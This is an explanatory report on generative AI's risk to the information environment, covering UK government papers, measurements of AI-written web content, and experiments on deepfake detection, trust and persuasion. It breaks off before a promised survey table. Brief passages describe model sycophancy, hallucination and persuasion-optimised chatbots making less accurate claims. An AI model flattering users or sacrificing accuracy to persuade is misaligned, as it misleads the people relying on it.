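# Degradation of the information environment as a generative AI risk

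## What the UK government said in October 2023

The UK government described degradation of the information environment as a risk of generative AI, which creates new text, images, audio or video. The information environment consists of the news, posts, search results, images and conversations from which people learn about public matters, and the institutions that produce and check them. The worry is that AI could fill this environment with realistic material that costs little to produce, some of it false, until people make worse decisions, lose trust in true information or stop paying attention.

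The phrase "degradation of the information environment" is a heading in the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper published in the last week of October 2023. A week later, the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit was the first of its kind, and attending countries agreed a declaration on AI safety on the opening day. They also agreed to support an international review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

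The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, published as Annex B to the discussion paper, describes a similar risk under the heading "Erosion of trust in information". Neither text commits the government to much. The discussion paper opens by saying that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the outside experts who commented on it.

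### The argument of the discussion paper

In October 2023, the UK government wrote that frontier AI models "can cheaply generate realistic content which can falsely portray people and events". Frontier AI was its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, recording or video that falsely portrays people or events. Synthetic content is the wider category of anything that AI wholly or largely produced, whether true or false. The government argued that because misleading content is cheap to produce, people and institutions that rely on it may make bad decisions, and people may come to trust true information less. A campaign that teaches people to be suspicious could reduce the first problem but worsen the second, because people could also become more suspicious of true information.

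The paper's scope fits poorly with this opening, because false portrayals of people are largely pictures and recordings, and the government expressly excluded narrow systems such as the image generator DALL·E 3. It did note that general-purpose models had begun to produce images, video and sound as well as text.

The government said that an abundance of information leads to "information saturation", in which people "turn off and ignore information, including whether it is verified or not". It said the problem is worse because information suppliers already trade off accuracy against what attracts attention, and because adults and children already overestimate their own ability to spot misinformation. Given these conditions, it called the risk "significant".

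Chatbots can also lead people to spread false information unintentionally. AI models sometimes produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, an error known as hallucination, and a user who does not notice can pass them on. This is misinformation, which people spread without intent to harm, rather than disinformation, which people spread in order to deceive.

The last step concerns news organisations, which debunk falsehoods. Search engines were starting to build AI answers into their results. If readers stop at those answers, fewer of them will reach the news articles underneath, and news organisations will lose business. Their decline would degrade the information environment further. This could happen even if the AI answers are accurate.

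The government then listed eight example harms:

- encouraging dangerous decisions, for instance by suggesting toxic substances as medicine;
- exposing young or vulnerable people to high-risk or age-restricted material, or shaping much of what they read;
- promoting skewed or radical views through sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user;
- reducing trust in true information, institutions and elections;
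- adding to bias in online media;
- inciting violence;
- worsening public health crises;
- deepening political division.

The first three items can happen in a private conversation between one person and a chatbot, without any flood of synthetic content. Only the fourth is about trust, and none is about saturation.

The government acknowledged that many of these harms "would not be novel to AI", but said AI might speed up existing trends. It described the long-term consequences as highly uncertain. It also acknowledged some benefits, citing work in which chat assistants improved conversations about divisive topics. It named authentication as one remedy. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer places in AI output. A related tool, the provenance record, is signed data showing where a file came from. The government did not yet consider watermarks fully reliable, and warned that the bodies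 needed to verify them might concentrate power among the big companies involved.

The paper covers deliberate deception separately, under misuse. The UK government distinguished "unintentional degradation of the information environment" from the deliberate use of AI to spread falsehoods, whether to persuade people on political issues or to cause disruption. It expected cheap, high-quality content to let more actors run disinformation campaigns, and messages tailored to individuals to persuade better than messages aimed at groups. It also acknowledged that human-written disinformation was already inexpensive, which limits how much of any increase in disinformation a further fall in price could explain.

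The distinction is useful because the two problems call for different responses. A government can sanction a hostile state that runs fake accounts, but it has nobody to sanction when a student repeats a chatbot's mistake. But the paper does not fully separate the two. It includes political division among the eight societal harms "through malicious and non-malicious mechanisms", and a tool that can falsely portray people is an obvious choice for anyone who wants to deceive.

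### Annex B and the probability yardstick

Annex B does not make the division. Its entry on trust covers fake news, personalised disinformation, the manipulation of financial markets and the undermining of criminal justice, most of which require someone with a motive. The UK government wrote there that generative AI "could lead to a pollution of the public information ecosystem" through "hyper-realistic bots" and deepfakes that influence public debate. It added that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, and risks eroding public trust in government while increasing polarisation and extremism.

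The forecast for 2026 is the most concrete claim in either paper, but it is less concrete than it looks. The annex treats "synthetic media" and "deepfakes" as the same thing, but a large share of online content could be synthetic and harmless, such as product descriptions or translated weather reports. The annex gives no source for the forecast, although the discussion paper cites a 2020 book by Nina Schick for a milder remark about AI's growing share of online content. The date is also past the annex's stated horizon of 2025.

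The UK government expressed how probable it thought these developments were using the probability yardstick, which ties certain words to ranges of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 75%. The full scale is at the end of the annex's web edition. The right-hand column below gives judgements from the annex that use each term.

| Term | Probability | Judgement in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
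| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing, by 2025 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks will rise as AI enters more physical systems |
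| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI will keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers |

The claims about polluted information and the volume of synthetic media carry no stated probability, although the annex gives one for hacking, crime and quantum computing. They use "could" and "risks eroding", which are not on the scale, and "could" fits a 5% chance as well as a 90% chance. The annex also doesn't define "large proportion", which might mean a share of web pages, posts, words or the things people look at. The closest it comes to a firm judgement is that risks to political systems and societies "will increase in likelihood to 2025", which gives a direction but no starting point.

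### The evidence in the footnotes

Annex B is based on research, expert insights, open sources and intelligence assessments, but it has no footnotes, so readers outside government cannot tell which kind of source supports which sentence. The discussion paper is easier to check because its passage on the information environment has sixteen footnotes (154 to 169).

The only percentage in the passage comes from *The genuine article?* (2022), a release by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom found that 30% of UK adults who go online, or 14.5 million people, were unsure whether online information was truthful or did not consider the question. A further 6% believed everything they saw. These figures on people's habits date from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show an effect of chatbots, and a single measurement cannot show a trend. They do support the more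 modest point that a large part of the public was already poorly defended against false information.

The same release supports the claim about overconfidence, for which the government cited an earlier qualitative study by Ofcom. In the 2022 research, 69% of adults said they were confident in identifying misinformation, but only 22% could identify the signs of a genuine post without making mistakes. Among children aged 12 to 17, the figures were 74% and 11%. Because the post was genuine, some of those who failed may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, and the release does not separate the two groups. Adults had less trouble with a fake social media profile, which about a quarter of the confident ones failed to identify.

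No footnote supports the sentence on information saturation. The Ofcom figure that directly follows is about people not asking whether information is true, which is different from disengaging because there is too much of it. The closest support is *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which is cited for the attention economy. In its workshops, participants worked through invented but plausible crises to find weak points in how a society produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. One theme was that abundant information spreads attention thin, so essential information may not reach everyone who needs it. Such workshops can show that a mechanism is plausible and where to look for it, but they cannot measure how often it operates. Thinly spread attention also does not amount to people giving up on information.

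The government cited press coverage of court cases to support its claim that the effects would arrive first in news, legal processes and public safety. In the best-known case, the family of a man killed in a crash involving a Tesla wanted to use recordings of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, talking about its self-driving technology. Tesla's lawyers said in a filing of 20 April 2023 that the company could neither admit nor deny that the recordings were authentic, because Musk was the subject of many deepfakes (quoted in Gizmodo). The judge rejected this argument, writing that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). Two defendants tried over the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 had also suggested that AI might have created or altered video of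 them.

These litigants sought what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. The cases show that people were trying this by 2023, but not that it worked, and in the Tesla case it failed. They also took place in court, where a judge can demand testimony about a recording. A voter watching a clip on a phone has no such help, and the cases provide little evidence about voters, newsrooms or public safety.

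The remaining press reports are even weaker evidence of a general effect. A Guardian article showed that journalists worried about whether readers would still trust real pictures. A CNBC report from May 2023 described publishers' fear that Google's new AI search would reduce their traffic, before anyone could have measured the loss. A Euronews story about a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot described a grave individual case but had little to do with public information. The government also cited an investigation of Facebook before the Capitol riot as evidence on violence, and a 2020 paper on COVID-19 misinformation as evidence on public health. Both concern events before the release of ChatGPT. They show that false information can do damage, which few people would dispute, but not how much AI adds.

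### From content to harm

Most of this evidence concerns one or two steps in a longer process. Someone has to make the synthetic content, and a platform, a search engine or another person has to distribute it. People then have to see it and either believe it or, knowing that fakes exist, begin to doubt things that are true. Finally, that belief or doubt has to change whom they trust or what they decide. If any step fails, the harm does not occur by that route.

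A large share of the web could be synthetic without people seeing much of it. Suppose half of all web pages were synthetic, but people opened each one a hundredth as often as a page by a human writer. Synthetic pages would then account for about 1% of page views. Annex B's forecast for 2026 concerns what is online, so it could be completely correct while readers noticed almost nothing. Synthetic media can also have an effect when no fake is involved. The Tesla lawyers could rely on the court knowing that fake recordings existed, without there being a fake recording of Musk.

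Stripped of their "coulds", the two papers come down to four claims that researchers can test.

The claim about volume is that synthetic content makes up a large and growing share of what is online. Testing this on text usually requires an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. The detector's error rates can greatly distort the result. If it wrongly flags 5% of human writing, it would label 5% of the text on the web as AI-written even if none of it were. How much synthetic content people see has to be measured separately.

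The government's claim about trust is that synthetic content makes people believe true information less. This is easily confused with a loss of discernment, which is the gap between how often people believe true items and how often they believe false ones. Suppose a group believes 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones, and constant talk of deepfakes lowers those figures to 50% and 10%. Discernment is still 40 points, but the group now rejects half of the true stories. A study that reports only discernment would miss the harm the government described.

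The overload claim is that people disengage as the quantity of material rises. Surveys can measure how many people avoid the news or no longer bother to check it. Showing that AI caused a change is harder, because people already had reasons to avoid the news before 2023.

The claim about news organisations is that AI answers weaken the outlets that debunk falsehoods by diverting their readers. A fall in traffic from search engines would establish that readers were diverted, but showing that the outlets were weakened would also require evidence that they lost income and did less checking as a result.

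## How much AI-generated content there is and who sees it

By early 2026, AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web. That fits the UK government's forecast that synthetic content could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. The share is much smaller among all web pages, old and new, and among the articles that Google ranks in its search results. On some social networks, however, people see a great deal of AI text.

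### Where the forecast for 2026 came from

A more dramatic version of the UK government's forecast was already in circulation when Annex B was published. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, said experts thought "as much as 90 %" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Its footnote cites Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes*. The UK government's discussion paper cites the same book in a passage on bias, which warns that future models might learn from a growing share of biased AI output, but takes neither a percentage nor a year from it. Annex B uses the same date as Europol, so the government may well have known the 90% figure, but nothing in the annex confirms this.

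Schick's own statements were narrower than Europol's, which covers all online content, including text. In an article for ICAEW, a British accountancy body, Schick wrote that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and allowed that this might be ambitious. Counting from 2020, the year her book was published, that means 2025 to 2027. In a later interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she spoke of "up to 90%" of audiovisual content by the end of the decade, and called it "a really punchy stat". Later retellings also left out the qualifications. For example, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) presents the 90% as Europol's own estimate, without the unnamed experts or the "as much as".

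None of these statements includes a method. Forecasts of this size also came from people with a commercial interest in AI. Riparbelli (2025), who runs the AI video company Synthesia, recalled in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. He conceded that the actual share is hard to measure.

### Counts of AI text

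Graphite, an agency that helps companies win readers through search engines, has most directly tested claims about the volume of AI-generated content. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, it ran three commercial AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers web pages in general. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025.

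| Count | Share | Detector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite: new web articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% mainly AI | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Flags 1.4–1.8% of human articles; misses 0.1–2.0% of AI ones |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*: crawlable pages, August 2026 | 22.9–24.4% fully AI or AI-edited | Pangram's open detector | Statistical model corrects for both kinds of error |
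| Russell and colleagues: US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% wholly or partly AI | Pangram | Flags 0.001% of human news articles by Pangram's figure, 0.08% of human texts in an outside test |

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Graphite looked at what publishers add to the web in a given quarter, while a count of all pages includes the many written before ChatGPT existed. In a Pew Research Center sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, but the share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release (Fortune, 2026). These newer pages must therefore have made up less than about 30% of the sample.

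Estimates also depend on how much AI text a page must contain to be counted. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, estimated in 2025 that 74% of new pages included AI content (cited in *DeGenTWeb*, 2026). A human article with one AI paragraph would count under that definition. Graphite required more than half of an article to be classified as AI-generated when it used two of its detectors, and relied on the overall classification from the third, GPTZero.

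The counts also differ on the trend. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% from the first quarter of 2025 onwards. Graphite suspects that publishers slowed down when they found that AI articles did badly in search. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that growth is speeding up. A steady AI share of new articles would still raise the AI share of all pages, but would not by itself make that growth accelerate. The extra growth may come from pages that Graphite excluded, such as shops and company sites.

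AI use varies widely between newspapers and between types of article. Russell and colleagues detected it in 1.7% of articles from papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. They also detected it in 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Advance Publications, which owns several regional news sites, used AI in 81% of its weather articles. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 4.5% of opinion pieces showed AI use, and 0.7% of news articles did.

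These counts all cover text. Schick's experts made their forecast about video, and it remains untested because nobody has produced a comparable count of video.

### How detector errors change the result

Suppose AI wrote 100 texts in a batch of 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 95 of the AI texts and 45 of the 900 human texts. The measured share is then 14%, although the true share is 10%. A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards:

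True share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

= (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10

Correcting for detector errors matters most when AI text is rare. When the same detector measures a share of 50%, its false positives and false negatives cancel out, so the true share is also 50%. These errors should therefore have little effect on Graphite's main figure, but the newspaper figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

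Pangram's false positive rate is disputed. Max Spero, its chief executive, put it at roughly one in 10,000 in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Graphite tested Pangram on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's launch, nearly all of which must have been written by people, and it flagged 1.84% of them. Some of these flags may be correct, because a website owner can rewrite an old article with AI without changing the date. But even if Graphite's error rates applied to newspapers, the 9.1% estimate for newspapers would fall only to about 7.5%. Pew's count has a similar baseline, since about 2% of pages showed signs of AI authorship five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

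AI text that detectors miss is a harder problem. Graphite estimated the miss rate by having three models write 2,000 articles each from short summaries, a fairly easy test for a detector. It did not test AI drafts that people had rewritten, though many writers use AI this way. Text from newer models may also be harder to detect. Both problems would make the true share of AI text higher than the measured share.

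This research has commercial ties. Pangram sells the detector that Russell and colleagues used, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The team did compare Pangram with its competitor GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human, but to only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI-generated. The two detectors handle mixed texts differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Graphite relied on free access to all three detectors it used, although it measured their errors itself and published the underlying classifications.

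### What people see

Graphite also found that AI had generated only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search results and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity retrieved, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In Graphite's first study of the web, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI ones. At those error rates, a measured share of 14% would mean a true share of about 10%.

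Part of the gap between the AI share of Google search results (14%) and of new articles (50%) may be due to age, since search results include articles from long before ChatGPT. The gap therefore doesn't show that Google filters out most AI writing. A ranked article may also get no clicks. Graphite suspects that AI articles receive less traffic than human ones but has not measured this.

Social networks look quite different. Pangram makes a browser extension that checks the posts its users scroll past, and some of those users agreed to share their results. The company analysed about a million posts on five platforms between April and June 2026. The Decoder gives the shares that Pangram judged to be fully AI-generated:

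| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These numbers measure exposure much better than a sample of the web does, and they undercut the idea that AI text sits on pages nobody visits. Their obvious weakness is that the readers selected themselves. Spero argues that people who install an AI detector tend to block or mute accounts that post AI text, so the true figures are probably higher. That is plausible, but they may also spend unusual amounts of time on LinkedIn, which supplied a third of the posts and nearly two-thirds of the AI content, so the figures for each platform are more informative than any overall average.

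Ordinary traffic data cannot show how many people see AI-generated content, because much of the traffic now comes from bots. Fortune, citing Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that bots made 61.9% of search requests in late August 2026. Even a perfect record of human exposure would include a lot of harmless material. An AI-written post about leadership may not deceive anyone, though it wastes a reader's time, which is relevant to the UK government's worry about overload.

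### Does a larger supply matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the main case against the volume argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (October 2023). They argued that people who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, while most other people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources. New falsehoods therefore compete with old ones for a small audience, and demand and reach limit misinformation. If they are right, making false content cheaper to produce changes little.

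Wack and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Generative propaganda* by studying a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site began to publish more, and on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But this leaves the argument about demand largely intact, since doubling output for the same readers does not double a site's influence. The operators do, however, gain more chances to publish a story that other people spread for them.

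The argument that AI-generated content reaches few people is weaker when the content appears in outlets that already have an audience. Russell and colleagues found hallucinations in 41% of the newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Only seven of 200 sampled articles with detected AI use disclosed it. When a local newspaper prints an invented detail, some of its readers have no other local source to compare it with. The UK government described this unintentional route, and Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about people who seek out false stories does not rule it out.

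### Elections and fact-checks

Counts of AI-generated misinformation in real elections have so far been low, which supports the sceptics. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 UK general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections.

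The 1% figure is often useful, but it is easy to misread because it is a share of what fact-checkers chose to examine, not of all posts. It also includes only the AI content that someone recognised. If fact-checkers had missed half of the AI content they examined, the true share could have been close to 2%, which is still small. AI-written text is especially easy to miss because a false paragraph looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Meta also had an interest in the figure being low.

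A low share makes sense because a falsehood can succeed with little technology. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) recorded a viral AI image of the EU politician Kaja Kallas as a Soviet pioneer. The same brief describes a viral story that anyone could make up without AI, in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, left Parliament after Viktor Orbán exposed damaging information about her.

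These election counts are two years old and predate OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator and the spread of video tools that anyone can use in a browser. They are good evidence that AI fakes did not flood the 2024 elections, but we can't infer much from them about a campaign or a war in 2026.

### AI search and news organisations

The discussion paper's remaining claim, that AI answers in search results harm news organisations, does not depend on false content. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) argues in a background report that generative AI is adding to the economic pressure on independent media. Some data on clicks are now available as well.

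*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Chapekis and Lieb, Pew Research Center, 2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

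The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the summaries because the study was not a randomised experiment. Google shows summaries for some queries more than others, and a person who asks a simple factual question might not have clicked on anything anyway. About 18% of the searches in the study produced a summary. If summaries caused the whole difference in click rates, they would have lowered the average rate from 15% to about 13.7%, a loss of roughly one click in twelve. The loss would grow as Google showed summaries more often. This estimate covers clicks to all kinds of website, so a news publisher could lose more or less.

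Riparbelli mentions that traffic to Wikipedia fell by a similar amount, 8% in a year, and attributes the fall to younger people's use of social video and AI search. Without a comparison group, the effect of AI cannot be separated from that of social video.

It is still unclear how losing clicks affects journalism. A newspaper that loses a twelfth of its search visitors might replace the lost revenue with subscriptions, or it might lay off the reporter who checks politicians' claims.

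## Experiments and surveys on detection, belief and trust

In experiments, most people do only somewhat better than chance at telling AI-generated media from real media. It is not as clear that this difficulty makes people less likely to believe true information. Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos, but international surveys up to 2025 show no fall in trust in news after the first months of ChatGPT.

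### Detecting AI text, voices and video

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people took AI text for human 77% of the time and cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. People also identified AI-generated videos 21.6% of the time with warning labels and 10.7% of the time without them. The experiments are sound, but their results are narrower than these summaries suggest.

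The 77% comes from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). In a Turing test, a person chats with an unseen partner and then judges whether the partner is human. Undergraduates chatted for five minutes with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o. They judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time. If half their partners had been human, they would have been right in about 47% of chats, slightly worse than chance. An earlier group of online participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, which is about 57% correct by the same calculation.

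GPT-4o's instructions helped it seem human. The original prompt, which Jones and Bergen (2024) published in an earlier version of the paper, told the model to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. In a later test, participants chatted with a person and a model at the same time and had to pick the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, but only 36% of the time when the prompt did not. These results support Annex B's concern about realistic bots, since anyone running a bot can write a prompt. They are weaker evidence about AI-written articles, because readers cannot ask an article questions.

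Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners two short clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said "same" about 80% of the time. Nobody had told them that some voices might be AI-generated, so the test resembled a scam call in which a criminal imitates a relative. A separate group, asked directly whether each voice was real, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips.

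*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested a general warning rather than labels on individual videos. UK adults watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise, one of which was a deepfake. In the group warned that at least one clip was fake, 21.6% picked out only the deepfake. Among those who chose a single clip, 39% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The 10.7% figure comes from a version released before publication, and The Independent's *Tom Cruise test shows people can’t detect fake videos* reported it as 10%. The researchers asked the unwarned group only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. About a third said yes, whether or not they had seen the deepfake.

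Video generators have improved a great deal since that experiment. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, close to the 62% or so they had predicted on average, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual answers were also more willing to share the clips. The researchers selected the AI clips for realism, so people might do better with a random sample from the web.

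Detection also depends on how a video was generated. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found that 87 viewers recognised as AI 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a text description. Viewers also mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time. On average, they labelled about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones as AI, so they gave that answer slightly less than half the time. These averages don't support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic.

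| Experiment | Material | AI items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, undergraduates | Five-minute text chats | 23% | 71% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clips | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video clips | About 57% | 64% |

In all three experiments, people rejected roughly a third of the real items. Some of this suspicion must come from the task, since the researchers had told participants to look for AI.

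Headline results can make people look worse at detecting deepfakes than they are. The UK consumer organisation Which? reported in a press release, *Ultra-realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* (2026), that 70% of 514 UK adults misclassified at least one of four videos, two real and two deepfakes. That would happen if people were right 74% of the time on each video and their mistakes were independent. The 74% figure is not far from the result in University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans, but people outperform AI* (2026), where people were right about two-thirds of the time on videos of people talking but did no better than chance on photographs of faces.

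### Warnings and belief in real videos

Researchers can test part of the UK government's claim about trust by telling people about deepfakes and then showing them real videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) did this in two online experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. The information did not help participants spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that videos were fake, including real ones. In the Tom Cruise experiment, 45% of participants selected more than one clip as deepfakes after the warning, so they must also have rejected at least one real video. However, Lewis and colleagues did not ask an unwarned group to pick out deepfakes, so they can't show how much of this the warning caused.

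A warning can also reduce discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. Suppose a warning cuts belief in false items from 40% to 30% and belief in true items from 70% to 55%. People believe fewer false items, but their discernment drops from 30 points to 25.

The warning does more damage if most of what people see is true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are true. Before the warning, people would wrongly reject 270 true items and believe 40 false ones, a total of 310 mistakes. After it, they would reject 405 true items and believe 30 false ones, a total of 435.

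Better teaching may help people detect deepfakes without making them distrust real images. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, short lessons on deepfakes improved discernment by up to 13 percentage points, and participants kept their trust in real images. The lessons included visual examples of common flaws and practice with feedback.

Labelling only the fake videos may not stop them from influencing viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 participants in total, using a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced viewers when an explicit warning had told them it was fake.

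### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Warnings about AI can reduce trust in a newspaper while leading people to read it more. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with online readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), describes the design. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

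The quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by 0.1. If trust follows a bell curve, this small drop would move the average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Immediately afterwards, readers in the treatment group made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's digital content. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher in this group, which Campante and colleagues say cut the rate at which subscribers left by about a third. Together, the retention figures imply that about 2 in 100 subscribers left over the period, instead of roughly 3 in 100. Their explanation is that a relatively reliable source becomes more valuable when misinformation is common, even if readers trust it less than before.

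This experiment is the best evidence that lower trust need not lead people to abandon the news. But its participants already read a well-known newspaper, and a small local outlet might not benefit in the same way. The treatment was a short quiz, which is quite different from seeing fakes for months or being deceived by one. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, although the main results depend less on what readers said about themselves because the study used browsing and subscription records.

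### The liar's dividend

Tesla's lawyers failed to persuade a judge that recordings of Elon Musk might be fake, but politicians may have more success with voters. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation.

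Politicians who falsely denied written reports gained support across party groups, and the denials worked better than apologising or staying silent. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* notes that even voters from the other party became more supportive. The same denials had little effect against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. In a further experiment, fact-checking could remove the gain in support.

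These results give only limited support to the idea that generative AI creates the liar's dividend. Politicians can dismiss a written report as fake news without mentioning AI, and did so long before ChatGPT. Deepfakes should matter most when the evidence is a video, but dismissing videos as fake mostly failed.

However, the video result may be out of date. It depends on people treating a recording as strong evidence, and the experiments predate generators such as Sora 2. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) limited their own finding with the word "currently" in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a summary for the Brookings Institution. If voters come to believe that anyone can fake a convincing video, a denial may work as well against video as against text.

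### Changing people's beliefs

AI authorship alone does not seem to make a false story more believable. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025) reports a June 2023 experiment in which 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each read three false news articles and rated how true they seemed. Ratings differed significantly with the article's topic and the reader's age, gender and politics, but not with whether a person or ChatGPT had written the article. The experiment used only false articles, so it cannot show whether AI writing affects belief in true ones.

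Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to individuals made little difference, although the UK government had expected personalised messages to be especially persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to pack its replies with information, had larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who optimises for persuasion may therefore spread misinformation without intending to, although this does not mean that the false claims were what persuaded people.

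Chatbots can also inform people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Chatbots increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as web search did. This is direct evidence that replacing search with chatbots need not leave people worse informed, at least when they are trying to learn about a particular issue.

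### Surveys before and after 2023

In Ofcom research published in July 2024, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months, and only 9% felt confident that they could identify one. The 43% is a poor measure of exposure because it leaves out deepfakes that people took for real and includes real videos that they wrongly thought were fake. It also doesn't show a rise from the 30% figure that the UK government took from Ofcom's 2022 research, because the questions were different.

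The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, has asked similar questions about news for longer. Its annual *Digital News Report* covers several dozen countries, and the table gives the averages.

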